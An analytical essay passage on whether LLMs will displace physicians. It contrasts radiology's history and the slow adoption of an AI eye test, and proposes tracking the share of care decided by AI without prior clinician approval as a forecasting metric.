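The best reason to expect a different outcome this time is that an LLM can do physicians' other tasks too. Software that flagged pneumonia still left the radiologist to consult, write the report and read everything else on the film. A system that takes the history, makes the diagnosis, chooses the drug and answers the patient's questions the next day leaves physicians much less other work to move to. It can also do the extra work that lower prices create. Radiology offers little guidance on such a system, because nobody had one during the decade in which the number of radiologists grew.

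The best reason to doubt that AI will take over most clinical roles within a few years is the record of the AI eye test. The test was accurate and legal, it had its own payment code, and up to half of its intended patients were going without an exam. Yet almost no clinic used it at scale in its first five years, for reasons that had little to do with its capability. A new AI doctor would face the same low fees and busy staff, and it does not yet have FDA authorization. But patients can open it on a phone, so clinics would not have to buy a camera.

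The figure to watch is the share of patient care in which AI makes decisions without a clinician's prior approval. Suppose that share is 0.1% at the end of 2026, which is probably an overestimate. To pass 50% by the end of 2030, it would have to double about every five months, reaching roughly 2% by the end of 2028 and 11% by the end of 2029. Insurers' and pharmacies' records could be used to measure the share if they marked such decisions. If it were still well under 2% at the end of 2028, the slow-adoption forecast would be right about this decade. If it had reached about 2%, hospitals would probably have started to offer fewer training places, and students choosing a specialty would have better reason to reconsider than Hinton's audience had.
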